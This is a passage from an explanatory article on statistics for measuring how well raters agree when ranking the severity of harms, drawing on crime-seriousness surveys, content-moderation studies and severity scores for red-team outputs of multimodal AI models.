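| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

Two raters whose rankings are unrelated have a Kendall's W of 0.50, as Legendre (2005) points out in *Species Associations*, a paper on using W in ecology. A reader who assumes that a W of 0 means "no agreement" would misread 0.50 as a sign of agreement.

In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (Gan, Mooney and colleagues, 2025), four annotators compared AI-generated reports, each a chart with a written interpretation, in sets of five. W ranged from 0.51 to 0.65 across six sets, and the researchers treat a sufficiently high W as a sign that people's preferences are stable. For four raters, those values convert to a mean ρ of about 0.35 to 0.53. That is well above chance, but any two annotators could still have ordered many of the reports differently.

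Legendre also warns that W suits only judges who are trying to measure the same property, which raters without shared criteria may not be doing.

### Ties

Raters who use a scale or sort cases into columns will tie some of them. Tied cases usually get the average of the places they occupy. If a rater only separates the six cases into a worse pile (A, B and C) and a milder pile (D, E and F), then A, B and C each get rank 2, and D, E and F each get rank 5.

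This rater never contradicts rater 1, but whether the statistics show perfect agreement depends on how they treat ties. Nine of the 15 pairs are concordant, none is discordant, and the other six are tied. Dividing by all 15 pairs gives a τ of 0.60. A common correction, τ-b, replaces the 15 with the square root of the product of the numbers of pairs that each rater left untied:

τ-b = 9 / √(15 × 9) = 0.77

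Goodman and Kruskal's gamma excludes tied pairs and gives 1. Gamma shows whether the raters ever contradict each other, while the other two measures also reflect how finely each rater divided the cases.

Ties affect ρ less. For these two raters, the short formula gives 0.89, and the correct method, an ordinary correlation of the averaged ranks, gives 0.88. AgreeStat compares two sets of lung measurements from 15 children. Each set contains four tied pairs, and correcting for ties changes ρ only from 0.741 to 0.739.

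To correct W for ties, analysts calculate t³ − t for each group of t tied cases, add the results over all raters to get T, and subtract mT from the denominator. Without this correction, ties make W too low.

### Agreement on scores

If raters score the cases, organisers may want to know whether the scores match as well as the order. For example, a lenient rater and a strict rater might score the six cases from 1 to 7, where 7 is most severe.

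| Case | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 3 |
| F | 1 | 2 |

The orders are identical, so ρ is 1, but the raters don't agree on a single score. Cohen's κ (kappa) measures agreement of this exact kind and corrects it for chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of cases on which the raters gave the same score. P_e is the share expected if each rater kept the same mix of scores but assigned them to cases at random. Here P_o is 0 and P_e is 5/36, so κ is −0.16, slightly worse than chance.

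Standard κ counts a disagreement between scores of 6 and 7 the same as one between 1 and 7. Weighted κ gives partial credit for scores that are close. With linear weights, a gap of two points counts twice as much as a gap of one, and with quadratic weights it counts four times as much.

Krippendorff's α (alpha) starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between scores given to the same case, and D_e is the average disagreement between scores drawn at random from all cases and raters. Analysts choose how to measure the disagreement between two scores, for example by squaring their difference. According to *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of how consistently language models judge text, α works with any number of raters and can handle missing scores. This is convenient when organisers divide a long list among raters.

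James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, that some versions of the intraclass correlation measure absolute agreement and others measure only consistency, which allows one rater to be stricter throughout. The choice of statistic makes a large difference for the lenient and strict raters.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |
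| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.88 |
| Krippendorff's α, squared differences | 0.86 |
| Weighted κ, quadratic weights | 0.85 |
| Weighted κ, linear weights | 0.53 |
| Cohen's κ | −0.16 |

ρ is the relevant figure for a developer deciding which fault to repair first, because both raters would give the same answer. But if the developer delays a release whenever a case scores 7, the two raters would reach opposite decisions, and ρ would not show this disagreement.

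### When nearly all the cases are severe

Red-team reports often contain only failures, so the cases may all be severe. This can make κ and α very low even when raters nearly always agree. Suppose two raters label 100 outputs as severe or mild and disagree on 10, five in each direction. The values of κ and α then depend on how many of the other 90 both raters labeled severe and how many they labeled mild.

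| | Mixed set | Nearly all severe |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say severe | 45 | 90 |
| Both raters say mild | 45 | 0 |
| Raters disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Same label | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's α | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the set where nearly all the cases are severe, each rater says "severe" 95% of the time. Two raters who did that at random would agree on 90.5% of outputs, so actual agreement of 90% is no better than chance. In terms of α, D_e, the disagreement expected by chance, is so small that even a little actual disagreement matches it.

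For two labels, Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement, P_e, as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of cases that the raters call severe. This gives 0.095 for the set of mostly severe cases, so AC1 remains high. James describes AC1 and AC2, its counterpart for ordered scales, as more stable than κ when one label dominates.

A high AC1 doesn't show that the raters can tell severe cases from mild ones. They never agreed that any output was mild, and two people who called almost everything severe without reading it could get a similar result. AC1 indicates how often a second rater would repeat a label. Someone ranking the cases needs to know whether the raters distinguish between the cases in the set, which α indicates.

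Correlations between rankings also depend on how much the cases differ in severity. Suppose two raters rank eight grave cases and eight trivial ones. Both put all the grave cases above all the trivial ones but order the cases within each group at random. Their ρ will average 0.75. With only the eight grave cases, it would average 0. The raters' ability to judge severity is the same in both exercises, so organisers could raise their agreement figure just by adding trivial cases. A forced-distribution sort doesn't prevent this, because raters still have to spread cases of almost equal severity over all the columns.

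### Agreement on the worst cases

Someone who will read only the top of a severity list may not care whether raters agree about the bottom. The simplest measure for that reader is top-k overlap, the number of cases that both raters place among their k most severe. Raters 1 and 2 share two of their top three cases, as do raters 1 and 3. Raters 2 and 3 share only case A.

Chance overlap depends on the length of the list. Two random rankings of n cases have an average of k²/n cases in common among their top k. For the top three, that is 1.5 cases in a list of six but about 0.05 in a list of 200. Raters 2 and 3 therefore share fewer of their top three cases than two random rankings would on average.

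Top-k overlap treats a case in fourth place the same as one in last place when k is 3, and it ignores the order within the top three. Rank-biased overlap avoids having to choose a single cut-off. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) introduced it in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings* for ranked lists such as search results, which may be incomplete or have only some items in common. Let A_d be the share of cases that two lists have in common in their first d places. Then

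RBO = (1 − p)(A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

The weights decline at a rate set by p, which is between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability that a reader who has looked at one case goes on to the next. This reader looks at two cases on average if p is 0.5, and ten if p is 0.9. The sum continues past the end of a six-case list, so the figures below assume that overlap remains complete after the sixth place.

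| Raters | ρ | Same worst case | Shared in top 2 | RBO, p = 0.5 | RBO, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.83 | No | 2 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.60 | Yes | 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.09 | No | 1 | 0.27 | 0.77 |

Rater 1 agrees more with rater 2 when agreement is measured by ρ, but more with rater 3 when it is measured by rank-biased overlap, because raters 1 and 3 both ranked the same case as worst. Which result matters depends on whether the organisers will use the whole list or only the top.

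A high rank-biased overlap can also be misleading. When p is 0.9, more than half the weight falls beyond the sixth place, where there are no cases left to compare. Two opposite orders of these six cases would still score 0.68. For short lists, organisers should choose a small p and report the score that random orders would get.

Severity scores are often tied. Rank-biased overlap originally required analysts to break ties at random or by an arbitrary rule, such as an item's identification number, as Corsi (2024) explains in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*. Corsi proposes three variants that account for ties and shows that their scores can differ substantially from the original's. An evaluator who breaks ties by case number could therefore change the apparent agreement about the worst cases.

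### Single-rater and pooled reliability

All the statistics so far compare individual raters. Organisers who average many raters' judgements may instead want to know whether another group of raters would produce the same average ranking.

Split-half reliability estimates agreement by comparing the rankings produced from two halves of the judgements. The result depends on how the judgements are split, so Hada and colleagues averaged the results of 100 random splits for their Reddit comments. They argue that standard agreement measures don't suit best–worst scaling because disagreement can be useful. If people can't agree which of two comments is more offensive, the comments rightly receive similar scores.

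The Spearman–Brown formula connects the reliability of one rater, r, with the reliability of the average of k raters:

Pooled reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averaging raters' rankings improves reliability because individual quirks tend to cancel out, while what the raters have in common remains. If single-rater reliability is 0.30, pooled reliability increases quickly with the number of raters.

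| Raters averaged | Pooled reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

The average ranking from many raters can be almost perfectly stable even when individuals agree only weakly. If severity judgements follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, two raters whose judgements correlate at 0.30 put about 60% of pairs of harms in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Adding more raters doesn't change that percentage.

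The formula also applies to split halves. The correlation between two halves is the reliability of half the judgements, so analysts use k = 2 to estimate the reliability of all of them. Hada and colleagues' split-half figure of 0.86 for rankings becomes 0.92. Each half contained 24 judgements per comment, and working backwards from 0.86 gives a reliability of only about 0.20 for one judgement. This estimate is rough because a single judgement records only whether a comment was the most offensive of four, the least offensive or neither. Both halves also used the same sets of four, so they may agree partly because each comment was compared with the same others.

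In the six-case example, the mean ρ of 0.50 gives a pooled reliability of 0.75 for the average of the three raters. Wong and Paritosh argue in *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) that researchers who use averaged ratings should report the pooled figure, because the single-rater figure makes their data look less reliable than they are. They twice collected new ratings for a well-known set of word pairs and found that a direct comparison, a formula and repeated resampling gave very similar pooled values.

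Their argument holds for data that people will use only as averages. When one evaluator in a red-team exercise decides which failures are most severe, the relevant figure is single-rater reliability. A pooled reliability of 0.98 from 100 raters would be a very poor guide to how closely that evaluator's list would match a colleague's.

Spearman–Brown also assumes that the raters are interchangeable, which may not be true when they have different standards. Suppose the medical and privacy pairs from the earlier sorting example each grew into a camp of 50 raters, with the same correlations of 0.80 within a camp and 0.10 between camps. The mean correlation would be 0.45 and the pooled reliability 0.99, so another 100 raters with the same mix would produce nearly the same average order. But the average orders of the two camps would correlate at only 0.12.

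### Small samples and chance

With only a few cases, two raters can produce similar orders by chance. A permutation test measures how likely this is by comparing the raters' actual agreement with the agreement found when the rankings are shuffled.

Six cases can be ranked in 720 different orders. Compared with rater 1's order, one is identical, five differ by a single swap of neighbours, six differ by two separate swaps, and nine have a Σd² of 6, like rater 2's. So 21 of the 720 orders, or 2.9%, match rater 1's at least as well as rater 2's does. Rater 3's order has a ρ of 0.60 with rater 1's, and 87 of the 720 orders, or 12%, match at least that well. A correlation of 0.60 from six cases is therefore weak evidence that two raters' rankings are related. With only three cases, as in the comparison of the overdose, the address and the slur, two raters would produce identical orders by chance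 one time in six.

According to StatsRef's *rank correlation* page, researchers had worked out the full distribution for up to eight items by 1939 and recommended an approximation for longer lists. Computers can now easily shuffle longer rankings thousands of times.

Legendre describes the same kind of test for W. The analyst calculates W, shuffles each rater's ranks independently, recalculates W, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the proportion of results, including the original, that are at least as large as the original W. An older shortcut compares m(n − 1)W with a chi-square distribution. In Legendre's simulations, the shortcut was too cautious when there were fewer than 20 judges, so it missed real agreement more often. In the six-case example, the shortcut gives a p-value of about 7%, while exact tables put it just under the usual 5% threshold.

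Agreement can be weak even when the p-value is small. Legendre treated 35 species of mite as judges that "ranked" 70 soil samples by how abundant each species was in them. W was only 0.069, equivalent to a mean ρ of 0.04, but the p-value was 0.0001. The test rejects only the hypothesis that all the rankings are unrelated, so a few judges who agree can be enough to produce a small p-value. The test can also miss agreement within small groups, as it did when Legendre simulated three groups whose members agreed with each other but tended to disagree with the other groups.

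Organisers can test whether one rater agrees with the rest by shuffling that rater's ranks and leaving the others' ranks unchanged. They could use this test to find people whose standards differ from the group's, then ask them why.

James recommends reporting confidence intervals, because a p-value doesn't show how precise an estimate is. If two raters' rankings of 16 cases have a ρ of 0.50, the approximate 95% interval is 0–0.80. With 200 cases, it narrows to 0.38–0.60. These intervals reflect uncertainty from the organisers' choice of cases, but not from which raters took part.

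The choice of raters may matter more. In the six-case example, organisers would have reported a ρ of 0.83 if they had recruited only raters 1 and 2, and 0.09 if they had recruited only raters 2 and 3. They would need more raters, rather than more cases, to learn which pair was more typical.

### Why verbal labels do not transfer

Researchers often describe agreement statistics in words. The best-known labels come from Landis and Koch (1977), who proposed them for κ. They called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a κ above 0.6 as acceptable and one above 0.8 as strong.

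James notes that other statistics have different conventions. Researchers often consider intraclass correlations above 0.75 strong, while correlations such as ρ and τ have no fixed thresholds. Researchers don't all accept even the thresholds for κ, and critics James cites consider them too rigid for subjective tasks.

The labels are unreliable even for a single set of scores, because they change with the statistic used. On Landis and Koch's scale, the lenient and strict raters have "poor" agreement with standard κ, "moderate" agreement with linear weights and "almost perfect" agreement with quadratic weights. For the three raters in the six-case example, the mean ρ would be "moderate" and W would be "substantial" on the same scale.

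Labels are especially misleading for pooled reliability, which depends on the number of raters. Hada and colleagues describe split-half values above 0.8 as "substantial reliability", which is reasonable for a ranking averaged across raters. But 100 raters can reach a pooled reliability of 0.80 when their single-rater reliability is only 0.04.

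## Surveys and card sorts in which people use their own standard of harm

Much of the early research on how people rank harms without shared criteria concerned crime. In 1927, Thurstone had 266 students at the University of Chicago compare 19 offences two at a time and choose the more serious. Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang (1964), in *The Measurement of Delinquency*, had judges, police officers and students in Philadelphia score descriptions of offences. Rossi, Waite and colleagues (1974), in *The Seriousness of Crimes*, had residents of Baltimore rate 140 offences. Different groups produced similar average rankings, and many criminologists concluded that the public broadly agrees about which crimes are worst.

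Critics, including Miethe (1982) in *Public Consensus on Crime Seriousness*, replied that the methods exaggerated the agreement. Averaging can do this, because the average rankings of large groups can match closely even when individuals agree only weakly. The choice of crimes matters too, because a list that runs from murder to vagrancy includes many pairs that are easy to rank. Both problems recur in newer research on online content and AI.

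### What people consider when they order harms

An average ranking also doesn't show why people ranked harms as they did. To learn their reasons, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues interviewed 52 people while they sorted cards for *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (2021). Forty were experts, most of whom worked on content moderation and policy, and 12 were ordinary social media users.

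The researchers started with 66 kinds of content that large social media platforms have rules against and condensed them into 20 categories. Each card had a category name and a few examples, such as spam and fake accounts for "platform abuse". Participants shared their screens on a video call and arranged the cards, which started in a random order, from most to least severe while thinking aloud. They could tie categories they found equally severe. The interviewer then asked why they had put each card above or below its neighbours.

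Nobody gave the participants a rule for ordering the cards, but many of the experts had jobs writing or applying platform policies, so they may have used similar criteria. They were also ordering whole categories, which can hide disagreement about individual posts.

Scheuerman and colleagues identified four types of harm in the interviews: physical, emotional, relational (damage to someone's reputation or relationships) and financial. Most participants thought physical harm could be the most severe. But the types often overlap. For example, a person whose intimate pictures appear online may suffer emotionally and also lose friends or income. The type of harm also doesn't determine its severity, because emotional harm can range from annoyance at spam to lasting trauma.

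Participants therefore also thought about the circumstances of each harm.

| Consideration | Participants who raised it | Effect on perceived severity |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 52 | Usually worse for the target than for a viewer |
| Medium | 52 | 27 considered images and video worse than text |
| Agency | 34 | Worse if the person harmed had no choice |
| Intent | 31 | More important than the outcome to 18, less important to 13 |
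| Scale | 26 | Worse if it harms more people or involves more attackers |
| Personal experience | 22 | Often worse if the participant had experienced something similar |
| Urgency | 22 | Worse if someone has to act quickly |
| Vulnerability | 22 | Worse for children, animals and marginalised groups |
| Public or private setting | 14 | No agreed direction |

Two people could apply the same consideration and still disagree. One expert put the sale of hard drugs near the bottom because buyers know what they are getting. A woman who belonged to groups for mothers of addicts ranked it as highly severe because she had read how drugs had ruined other families' lives. A former deputy sheriff ranked pornography first because she associated it with violence, and nobody else placed it near the top. When considering public and private settings, one participant thought private sexual blackmail was especially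 dangerous because victims don't know whom to tell, while another stressed that public harassment drives people out of online discussion altogether.

Participants agreed more about children. Nearly everyone ranked direct harm to children first, and most put it above coordinated attacks on many adults. But ordinary users ranked the promotion of self-injury and eating disorders lower on average than industry experts did. Some participants reasoned that people who see such content can still choose whether to act on it. Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that the experts may have learned more about its effects through their jobs.

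Participants gave little weight to whether content was legal, and even those with legal expertise didn't think the law determined severity. They also didn't rank content as more severe because it was common. Child exploitation is much rarer than spam, but participants considered it far worse. They seem to have judged severity separately from frequency, although the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had trouble separating severity from likelihood.

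Scheuerman and colleagues used the card sorts to prompt discussion and reported no measure of how closely the sorts matched. Their findings are more useful for understanding why two raters might disagree than for estimating how often they would.

### Differences between countries

The same team measured disagreement between countries in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021). They surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. The survey covered all 66 kinds of content from which the team later made the 20 cards. Each person judged a random 33, so each kind was judged by about 100 people in each country.

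For each kind of content, participants read about an imaginary Facebook post in their country's main language. They said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The question about fines drew on the legal principle that punishment should be proportionate to harm. Participants could enter any amount from zero upwards, and one participant entered a fine of 10¹⁷.

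To limit the effect of such answers, the researchers capped the highest 5% of values. They then rescaled each person's answers to run from 0 to 550,000, which removed differences in currency and in what people consider a large sum. They measured the severity of each kind of content in each country as the average of its rescaled fines and removal costs.

In every country, severity grew roughly exponentially from the bottom of the ranking to the top. With x as a kind of content's place counted from the bottom, the researchers fitted

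Severity = A × e^(kx)

The fitted curves had the same shape across countries, but the growth rate k ranged from 0.015 in India to 0.031 in Vietnam, so each place up the list added about 1.5% to the fitted severity in India and 3.1% in Vietnam. Over the whole list, fitted severity grew by a factor of about 2.7 in India and 7.5 in Vietnam.

On an exponential curve, neighbouring places are further apart near the top than near the bottom, which a ranking cannot show. In the United States, imagery of child exploitation scored nearly 15 times as high as clickbait, the mildest kind. When participants rated how upsetting the same content was on a five-point scale, the ratio was only 1.9. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the scale's upper limit compressed the differences. That is plausible, but the questions also differed, and a person might want a heavy fine for a scam that doesn't upset them much.

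The common shape is also weaker evidence of a shared sense of severity than it appears. Any set of scores rises steadily once sorted by size, so a smooth curve would often fit well even if people in two countries had completely different priorities.

The rankings differed between countries. Those from India and the Philippines were the most similar (correlation of 0.89), followed by those from Brazil and the United States (0.88). Those from Egypt and Vietnam were the least similar (0.63), followed by the United States and Vietnam (0.65) and Brazil and Egypt (0.66).

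Jiang and colleagues sorted the countries into five clusters: Brazil with the United States, India with the Philippines, Indonesia with Vietnam, and Egypt and Turkey each alone. The clusters were poorly separated, with a silhouette score of only 0.13 out of a maximum of 1. The American ranking correlated more strongly with the Philippine one (0.84), which was in a different cluster, than the Indonesian ranking did with the Vietnamese one (0.81).

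The disagreements are easier to see by topic. The table gives the median rank of the kinds of content in each topic, from 1 (most severe) to 66 (least severe).

| Topic | Ranked most severe in | Ranked least severe in |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to vulnerable groups | United States (5.5) | Egypt (18.5) |
| Financial harm | Vietnam (15) | Egypt (22) |
| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | Egypt (15) | Turkey (42) |
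| Self-harm | Indonesia (23.5) | Vietnam (40.5) |
| Violence | United States (23) | Philippines (46) |
| Regulated goods, such as drugs | Vietnam (23) | Egypt (48.5) |
| Sexual content | Egypt (21.5) | Vietnam (43.5) |
| Platform abuse and spam | Indonesia and Vietnam (56.5) | Egypt and Turkey (61.5) |

Countries differed most in how they ranked the sexualisation of minors and depictions of self-injury, with 45 places between the highest and lowest rank for each. The gap was 43 places for adult sexual activity, sexually explicit language and marijuana sales. It was at least 33 places, or half the list, for 18 of the 66 kinds of content, and one place for clickbait.

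These gaps are between only the two most extreme countries, so they exaggerate the typical difference. If eight countries' rankings were random, the average gap would be about 51 places. The correlations are a better measure of general agreement, but they are based on averages of many people, so they don't show how closely any two individuals agreed. Random variation in who took part would make two countries look less alike than they are.

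Jiang and colleagues deliberately offer no cultural explanation for the differences and warn that guesses could reinforce stereotypes. Some of the variation may come from the survey itself. Each kind of content had only one scenario, and translation could make that scenario sound more or less serious. The scenarios were also based on categories that American companies had largely devised.

Answers to the question about fines also depend on how much people blame the poster. Someone who considers a picture of self-injury extremely dangerous might still refuse to fine the person who posted it, believing that person needs help. If this answer were more common in some countries than in others, their rankings would differ even if everyone agreed about the danger.

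### Ratings of requests to AI systems

The study by Li and colleagues is closer to a severity exercise for AI, since all 100 of their American raters judged the same 150 requests. The researchers had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 existing requests, at levels from 0 (harmless) to 1 (plainly harmful). An algorithm then selected 150 that covered a range of harms and values. To include borderline cases, the researchers aimed to take 64% of the 150 from levels 0.4 to 0.6.

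Raters saw the requests in random order and scored each from 0 to 100, with examples only for the two ends of the scale. The researchers included attention checks, in which raters had to enter a number in a particular range, and excluded the eight of 108 recruits who failed. These checks had nothing to do with harm, so they didn't penalise people for having unusual standards.

The language model's intended level correlated at 0.59 with the average human rating. This measures how well the model's intended order matched the group's order, not how well individual raters' orders matched each other. The correlation would probably have been higher with fewer borderline requests. Raters had no trouble with clear cases. On average, they gave 92 to three plainly harmful requests and 7 to three harmless ones that the researchers had added as a check.

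Raters disagreed most about requests at middle-to-high levels, from 0.4 to 0.8. One such request was about which objects people most often use to injure themselves, according to academic literature. A rater who imagines a psychology student asking might consider it harmless, while one who imagines a person in crisis might score it close to 100.

Some of this pattern is arithmetic. On a scale that stops at 100, the standard deviation, a measure of how far ratings spread around their average, can't exceed about 27 points for a request with an average rating of 92, but it can reach 50 points for one with an average of 50. A similar limit affects Jiang and colleagues' finding that countries agreed most about the top and bottom of the list, since content can only be near the bottom overall if most countries rank it low. People may find moderate harms harder to judge, but these studies would show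 some concentration of disagreement in the middle even if they didn't.

Li and colleagues don't report how closely individual raters agreed, but single-rater reliability was probably at least 0.27. The features of the requests explained 27% of the variation in ratings, so the requests themselves must explain at least that much. The share that the requests explain is roughly the single-rater intraclass correlation for absolute agreement.

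Agreement in Li and colleagues' study was higher than among Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, who had a detailed rubric, but this doesn't mean that people agree more without one. The psychiatrists judged only responses to mental-health messages, while Li and colleagues' requests ranged from everyday questions to serious crimes, and a wider range tends to increase agreement.

A more important limitation for evaluators is that the raters judged requests, not outputs. The researchers told them to imagine that the AI system had given a helpful and accurate answer. A parent's question about the correct dose of a painkiller would score close to 0, because an accurate answer helps the child. But an evaluator has to rank failures, such as an answer that gives ten times the correct dose. Raters also had to imagine the answer themselves, so two people may have disagreed because they imagined different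 answers.

### Strict raters and different standards

Two raters' scores in Li and colleagues' study could differ because one rater was stricter or because they disagreed about which requests were worse. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) proposes measures that help distinguish these two causes. The measures compare a rater's scores with yes-or-no verdicts on whether each output is unsafe. The verdicts can come from trained raters who follow guidelines or from the other crowd raters.

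The first measure, monotonic precision area, reflects whether a higher score reliably means a more severe output. The second, weighted recall area, is the probability that a rater gives a randomly chosen unsafe output a strictly higher score than a randomly chosen safe one.

In the following invented example, two raters score the same 100 outputs from 0 to 4. Trained raters have called half of the outputs unsafe, and each of the two raters gives each of the five scores to 20 outputs.

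| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs among those scored 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Among those scored 1 | 30% | 60% |
| Among those scored 2 | 50% | 60% |
| Among those scored 3 | 70% | 60% |
| Among those scored 4 | 90% | 60% |
| Monotonic precision area | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Weighted recall area | 0.75 | 0.58 |

To calculate the monotonic precision area, the analyst takes the unsafe share at each score, subtracts the highest share found up to each lower score, and adds the differences. For rater A, the differences sum to 0.2 at a score of 1, 0.6 at 2, 1.2 at 3 and 2.0 at 4. The total is 4.0, and dividing it by 6, the largest possible total for a five-point scale, gives 0.67. Rater B's differences sum to 0.5 at each of the four scores, so the total is 2.0 and the result is 0.33. Rater B can pick out many of the safe outputs, but the outputs this rater scores 4 are no more likely to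 be unsafe than those scored 1.

Mishra and colleagues tested the measures on simulated raters. When raters shifted some of their scores downwards, their weighted recall area fell but their monotonic precision area hardly changed. Others gave 0 to everything except the most severe items, which they scored at random from 1 upwards. Their monotonic precision area fell sharply, while their weighted recall area and ordinary rank correlations changed little.

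A low monotonic precision area can mean that a rater ignores part of the scale or applies a different standard from the people who supplied the verdicts. Mishra and colleagues recommend looking at the outputs concerned to find out which. They also warn against using the measures to exclude groups whose scores don't match the chosen standard.

The researchers applied the measures to images made by AI systems, so the raters here judged outputs together with the prompts that produced them. Members of the public from 30 groups, defined by gender, age and ethnicity, scored each image from 0 to 4 according to their own perceptions.

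When the verdicts came from trained raters, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision areas. For sexual images, the area was 0.34 for Latinx raters and 0.45 for white raters. But the Latinx and East Asian groups separated safe from unsafe images about as well as the other groups did, so they seem to have differed from the guidelines mainly on finer degrees of severity.

When the rest of the crowd supplied the reference verdicts, Black groups instead had the lowest values on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's judgement may not reflect how severe historically marginalised groups perceive harms to be. Changing the reference therefore changed which raters looked unusual. An organisation that screened raters by how well they matched the majority could lose people who see harms that the majority overlooks.

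Raters' scores matched the trained raters' verdicts less closely for bias than for sexual or violent content. For bias, Latinx and Black raters' scores matched the verdicts most closely, possibly because the guidelines reflected their experience of stereotyping.

### How much raters' backgrounds explain

Despite the differences between groups, people from the same background mostly didn't share a standard of harm in the image data. Agreement within each age, gender and ethnic group was between 0.23 and 0.27 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, and agreement with people outside the group was almost the same. Even Black raters, the most distinct ethnic group, agreed only slightly more with each other (0.26) than with everyone else (0.23).

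Individual traits also explained little of the variation in ratings in Li and colleagues' study. They accounted for 2.3% of it, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits, such as political views together with experience of online abuse. More educated people, men and liberals tended to give lower ratings, while frequent users of social media gave higher ones.

Even these figures overstate how much traits influence a ranking, because a trait changes a person's order only if it raises ratings for some kinds of request more than others. Li and colleagues found several such effects, but they were tiny. The largest involved sexual content and a preference for authority over universal concern for others. When both were one standard deviation above average, the combination added 0.036 standard deviations to the expected rating.

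Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, had 17,280 Americans each rate 20 online comments for toxicity and found larger effects. Raters who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of calling a comment toxic as otherwise similar raters, which is equivalent to a 62% chance instead of 50%. Again, this may reflect only how strict people are.

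People who had personally suffered online harassment were more likely to call comments toxic, in line with Li and colleagues' results. But people who regularly saw others targeted had lower odds of doing so (odds ratio 0.78), and Kumar and colleagues think desensitisation may be the reason. An organiser who recruits raters with "experience of online abuse" could therefore get people who are unusually strict or unusually lenient.

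Raters disagreed to some extent on 85% of the comments, partly because of how the researchers chose them. In a pilot, people agreed least on comments to which an automated classifier gave a middling toxicity score, so the researchers included more of those. Half of the final set came from a range where agreement in the pilot was only 65% to 68%, compared with 90% for the comments that the classifier scored as least toxic.

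The wording of the question can also affect which standard people use. Before the main survey, Kumar and colleagues asked people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic". About 60% mentioned insulting or demeaning language for "toxic", compared with 43% for "offensive". Around 10% mentioned off-topic or unconstructive comments for "toxic", but nobody did for "hateful". Raters with no other criteria may rely on the question's wording, so asking which output is "worst", "most harmful" or "most severe" could produce different rankings.

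Mishra and colleagues applied their measures to the same comments and found that raters aged 18 to 24 matched the rest of the crowd best. This may be because young people use the websites where the comments appeared and understand the slang and insults. If so, the age difference comes partly from knowledge, and explaining the slang to older raters might reduce it without changing anyone's values.

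Although traits explain little, people seem to have personal standards that are at least partly consistent. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a language model, one rater's scores for 100 requests and had it predict that rater's scores for the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points out of 100, compared with about 25 when it was given the group's average scores instead. A rater's previous judgements therefore contain information that isn't in the group average, though some of it may concern how strict the rater is rather than which harms they consider worse.

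## Severity judgements of AI outputs by annotators and by language models

Teams that test AI systems often have several people or several language models judge the same outputs, then report how well the judgements agree. Most teams give their raters at least some shared criteria, such as a definition, a list of harms or a full rubric. The figures therefore measure how much disagreement remains with shared criteria, not how closely people would agree using only their own standards. Agreement coefficients range from under 0.1 to over 0.9.

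### Scores for red-team outputs

In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) tested four models that accept both text and images. A team of 26 red teamers wrote 726 prompts meant to draw out illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour, and each model answered every prompt. Seventeen trained raters then scored the 2,904 outputs from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had produced them. Each output received about 16 scores.

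The researchers told raters to consider the potential real-world impact and gave them a one-line description of each severity level. For example, level 3 meant noticeable harm that someone could manage with some effort, and level 5 meant severe harm that might be irreversible. Raters had to decide for themselves which level fit a leaked address or a piece of disinformation.

Krippendorff's α was 0.80 across all the outputs, but this doesn't show that raters agreed about which failures were worst. Counts in a follow-up study, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), show that about two-thirds of these scores were 1s. Raters can agree that an output is harmless and still disagree about how to rank the harmful ones.

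An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose all the raters give a 1 to the same two-thirds of outputs, then score each of the others 2, 3, 4 or 5 at random. With squared differences, α would be 0.77 for the whole set and 0 for the harmful third. Van Doren and Ford's raters almost certainly did better than that, but it's impossible to tell how much better from the overall α. For one model, Pixtral 12B, more than 20% of disagreements were at the top of the scale, where someone ranking failures mostly works. Van Doren and Ford attribute these disagreements to inconsistent perceptions of severe harm.

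Ford and colleagues later ran the same prompts on four newer models. Twelve raters scored the new outputs on the same scale, and the researchers reported three measures of agreement for all eight models.

| Model | Scored "not at all harmful" | Exact agreement | Krippendorff's α | Gwet's AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Qwen Omni | 66% | 67% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 61% | 60% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
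| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Pixtral Large | 45% | 46% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
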